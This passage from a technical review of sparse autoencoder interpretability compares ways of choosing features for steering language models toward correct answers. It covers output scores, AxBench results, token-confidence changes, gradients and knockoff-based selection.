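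A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

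This helps explain why a feature can predict correctness without improving answers. An input feature can detect that the model lacks knowledge, but steering with it doesn't supply that knowledge. An output feature changes what the model writes, but it favours the same tokens on every question, even though the right answer varies.

Steering may still work when a feature's output score is low. Ferrando and colleagues induced refusals with an entity feature, and the best entity features were in the middle layers, where output scores are usually close to zero. The score measures only whether a feature promotes the tokens its own direction favours, so it can miss effects that develop through later layers.

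### Better selection for steering

Filtering by output score does help SAE steering on AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers. A judge model rates the concept, the fluency and how well the answer follows the instruction, and the overall score runs from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
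| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement they claim is relative to the scores AxBench reported. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the filtered features score 1.9 times as high in layer 20 and 1.2 times as high in layer 31. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Each concept in the benchmark has one SAE feature, so discarding a feature appears to discard its concept, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts.

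Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, proposed a criterion that does not depend on particular tokens. They amplify one feature and measure the change in the model's confidence about the next token. With $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for the $k$ highest probabilities,

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}.$$

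The best results came with $k = 1$. If amplification raises the highest probability from 0.3 to 0.6, $C_1$ falls from 1.20 to 0.51, a change of −0.69. Features that cause large changes in $C_1$ in either direction are candidates for steering.

The mean steering scores below cover 90 autoencoders, 30 for each model:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
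| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper's headline gain of 52.52 per cent over the output score is a difference in percentage points between two improvements over the unselected features. The direct gains in this table are 41, 37 and 13 per cent. They may still be too high, because Wang and colleagues formed several groups of features for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best.

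The change in confidence also doesn't show whether an effect is useful or harmful. A feature that makes the model write the digit 8 repeatedly, like the one Tahimic and Cheng found, could score very well. On a multiple-choice question, greater confidence counts equally whether the chosen letter is right or wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen got close to LoRA's AxBench score by improving the labels. They matched each feature's activations with the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best-matching pairs whose output score passed a low threshold. On several of the forums, features in Gemma 2 9B steered about as well as LoRA, though less well than prompting. Removing the output score reduced performance only modestly, so for topics such as baseball, accurately labelled activations can predict a feature's effect well. Unlike correctness, a topic is expressed by the same words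 in nearly every answer.

### Why correlations cannot settle the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show mathematically why no statistic based only on observed activations and outputs can determine the effect of steering in general. For example, suppose one feature responds to a familiar name and another to a birthplace the model has retrieved, and their activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, are equal on every prompt. Both features then correlate perfectly with the score of the right answer, $F$, whether $F = z_1$ or $F = z_2$. The observed data are identical in the two cases, so the t-statistic and mutual information are also the same. But raising $z_1$ alone by one unit raises the score by one unit if $F = z_1$ and leaves it unchanged if $F = z_2$.

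The gradient provides the missing information, because it comes from the model's own computation. For a small steering step along a feature's direction $d$, the average effect per unit is

$$d^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla F(h)\big],$$

where $h$ is the activation vector. One backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it for every feature. Unlike the attribution score in HalluSAE, the gradient includes effects that pass through later layers.

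Guo and colleagues compared gradients with linear probes in four combinations of model and autoencoder, covering GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When setting a feature to zero changed the output, the gradient had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. The probe was right in only 17 to 35 per cent, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because the probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens.

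They measured the log-probability of a particular answer and did not study whether the model was right. They also judged sets of features by the size of their effect, but a large effect can be harmful. To study correctness, it would be better to differentiate the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, reaches a similar conclusion using mutual information. When right and wrong answers are equally common, a feature active on 60 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones provides 0.029 bits of information about correctness, while a feature active on half of each provides none.

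Morise estimates how adding each feature's direction would change the activation rates of all the features, and chooses the features whose directions bring those rates closest to the rates on a target dataset. Unlike selection by mutual information, this can choose a feature that provides no information by itself, if its direction shifts other features toward the target rates. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with harmful and harmless responses, many of the chosen features were about equally active on both. Six of the ten most influential had no direct connection with safety and responded to phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". Steering with these ten features gave the best overall safety scores of the steering methods compared.

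Ranking features by how well they separate right from wrong answers could therefore miss some that are useful for steering. But Morise did not test correctness. Using the method for correctness would move a model's activation rates towards those of its right answers, which would also reproduce the topics and formatting that happen to be common in them.

### A combined procedure

For a correctness feature, the researcher could start with about 4,000 labelled answers and narrow the dictionary to a few hundred candidates using feature activity but not the labels. A minimum activation rate would be a better filter than average activation strength because it would keep more of the rare features. The researcher would then run knockoffs with the model's answer probability as an extra input. Since the method rejects features that add no information about correctness beyond the other inputs, this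 would help remove features that only repeat the model's confidence.

Two checks would show whether the knockoffs are good enough. The first is to shuffle the labels. Every selection is then false, so at $q = 0.1$ the method should select one or more features in at most a tenth of the shuffles. The second, more demanding check is to generate labels that depend on, say, 20 known features and count how many other features the method selects.

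The researcher would then use the 0.7 similarity rule to look for the selected features in an autoencoder trained on the same layer with a different seed, and measure each matched pair's AUROC on new answers. If a feature has no match but a new search in the second autoencoder finds an equally good predictor, the prediction is reproducible but the feature's description is not. A researcher who only wants to flag errors can stop after this test.

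To shortlist features for steering, the researcher could use the gradient of the difference in score between the right answer and the best wrong one. This gradient should be computed separately for questions the model gets right and wrong, because a direction that helps with one group may hurt the other. As a final test, the researcher would steer the model on new questions at several strengths, allowing only valid answers, and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. These counts would be compared with those from steering random features in the same layers at the same strengths.

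Several correctness studies evaluated their features on held-out answers. Cho and colleagues also pruned features by validation accuracy and ran controls with shuffled labels and random features. None of the studies appears to have used knockoffs, repeated its search in an autoencoder trained with another seed, or selected features by output score or change in token confidence. None appears to have tested the same features for all three of chance discovery, reproducibility and effect.
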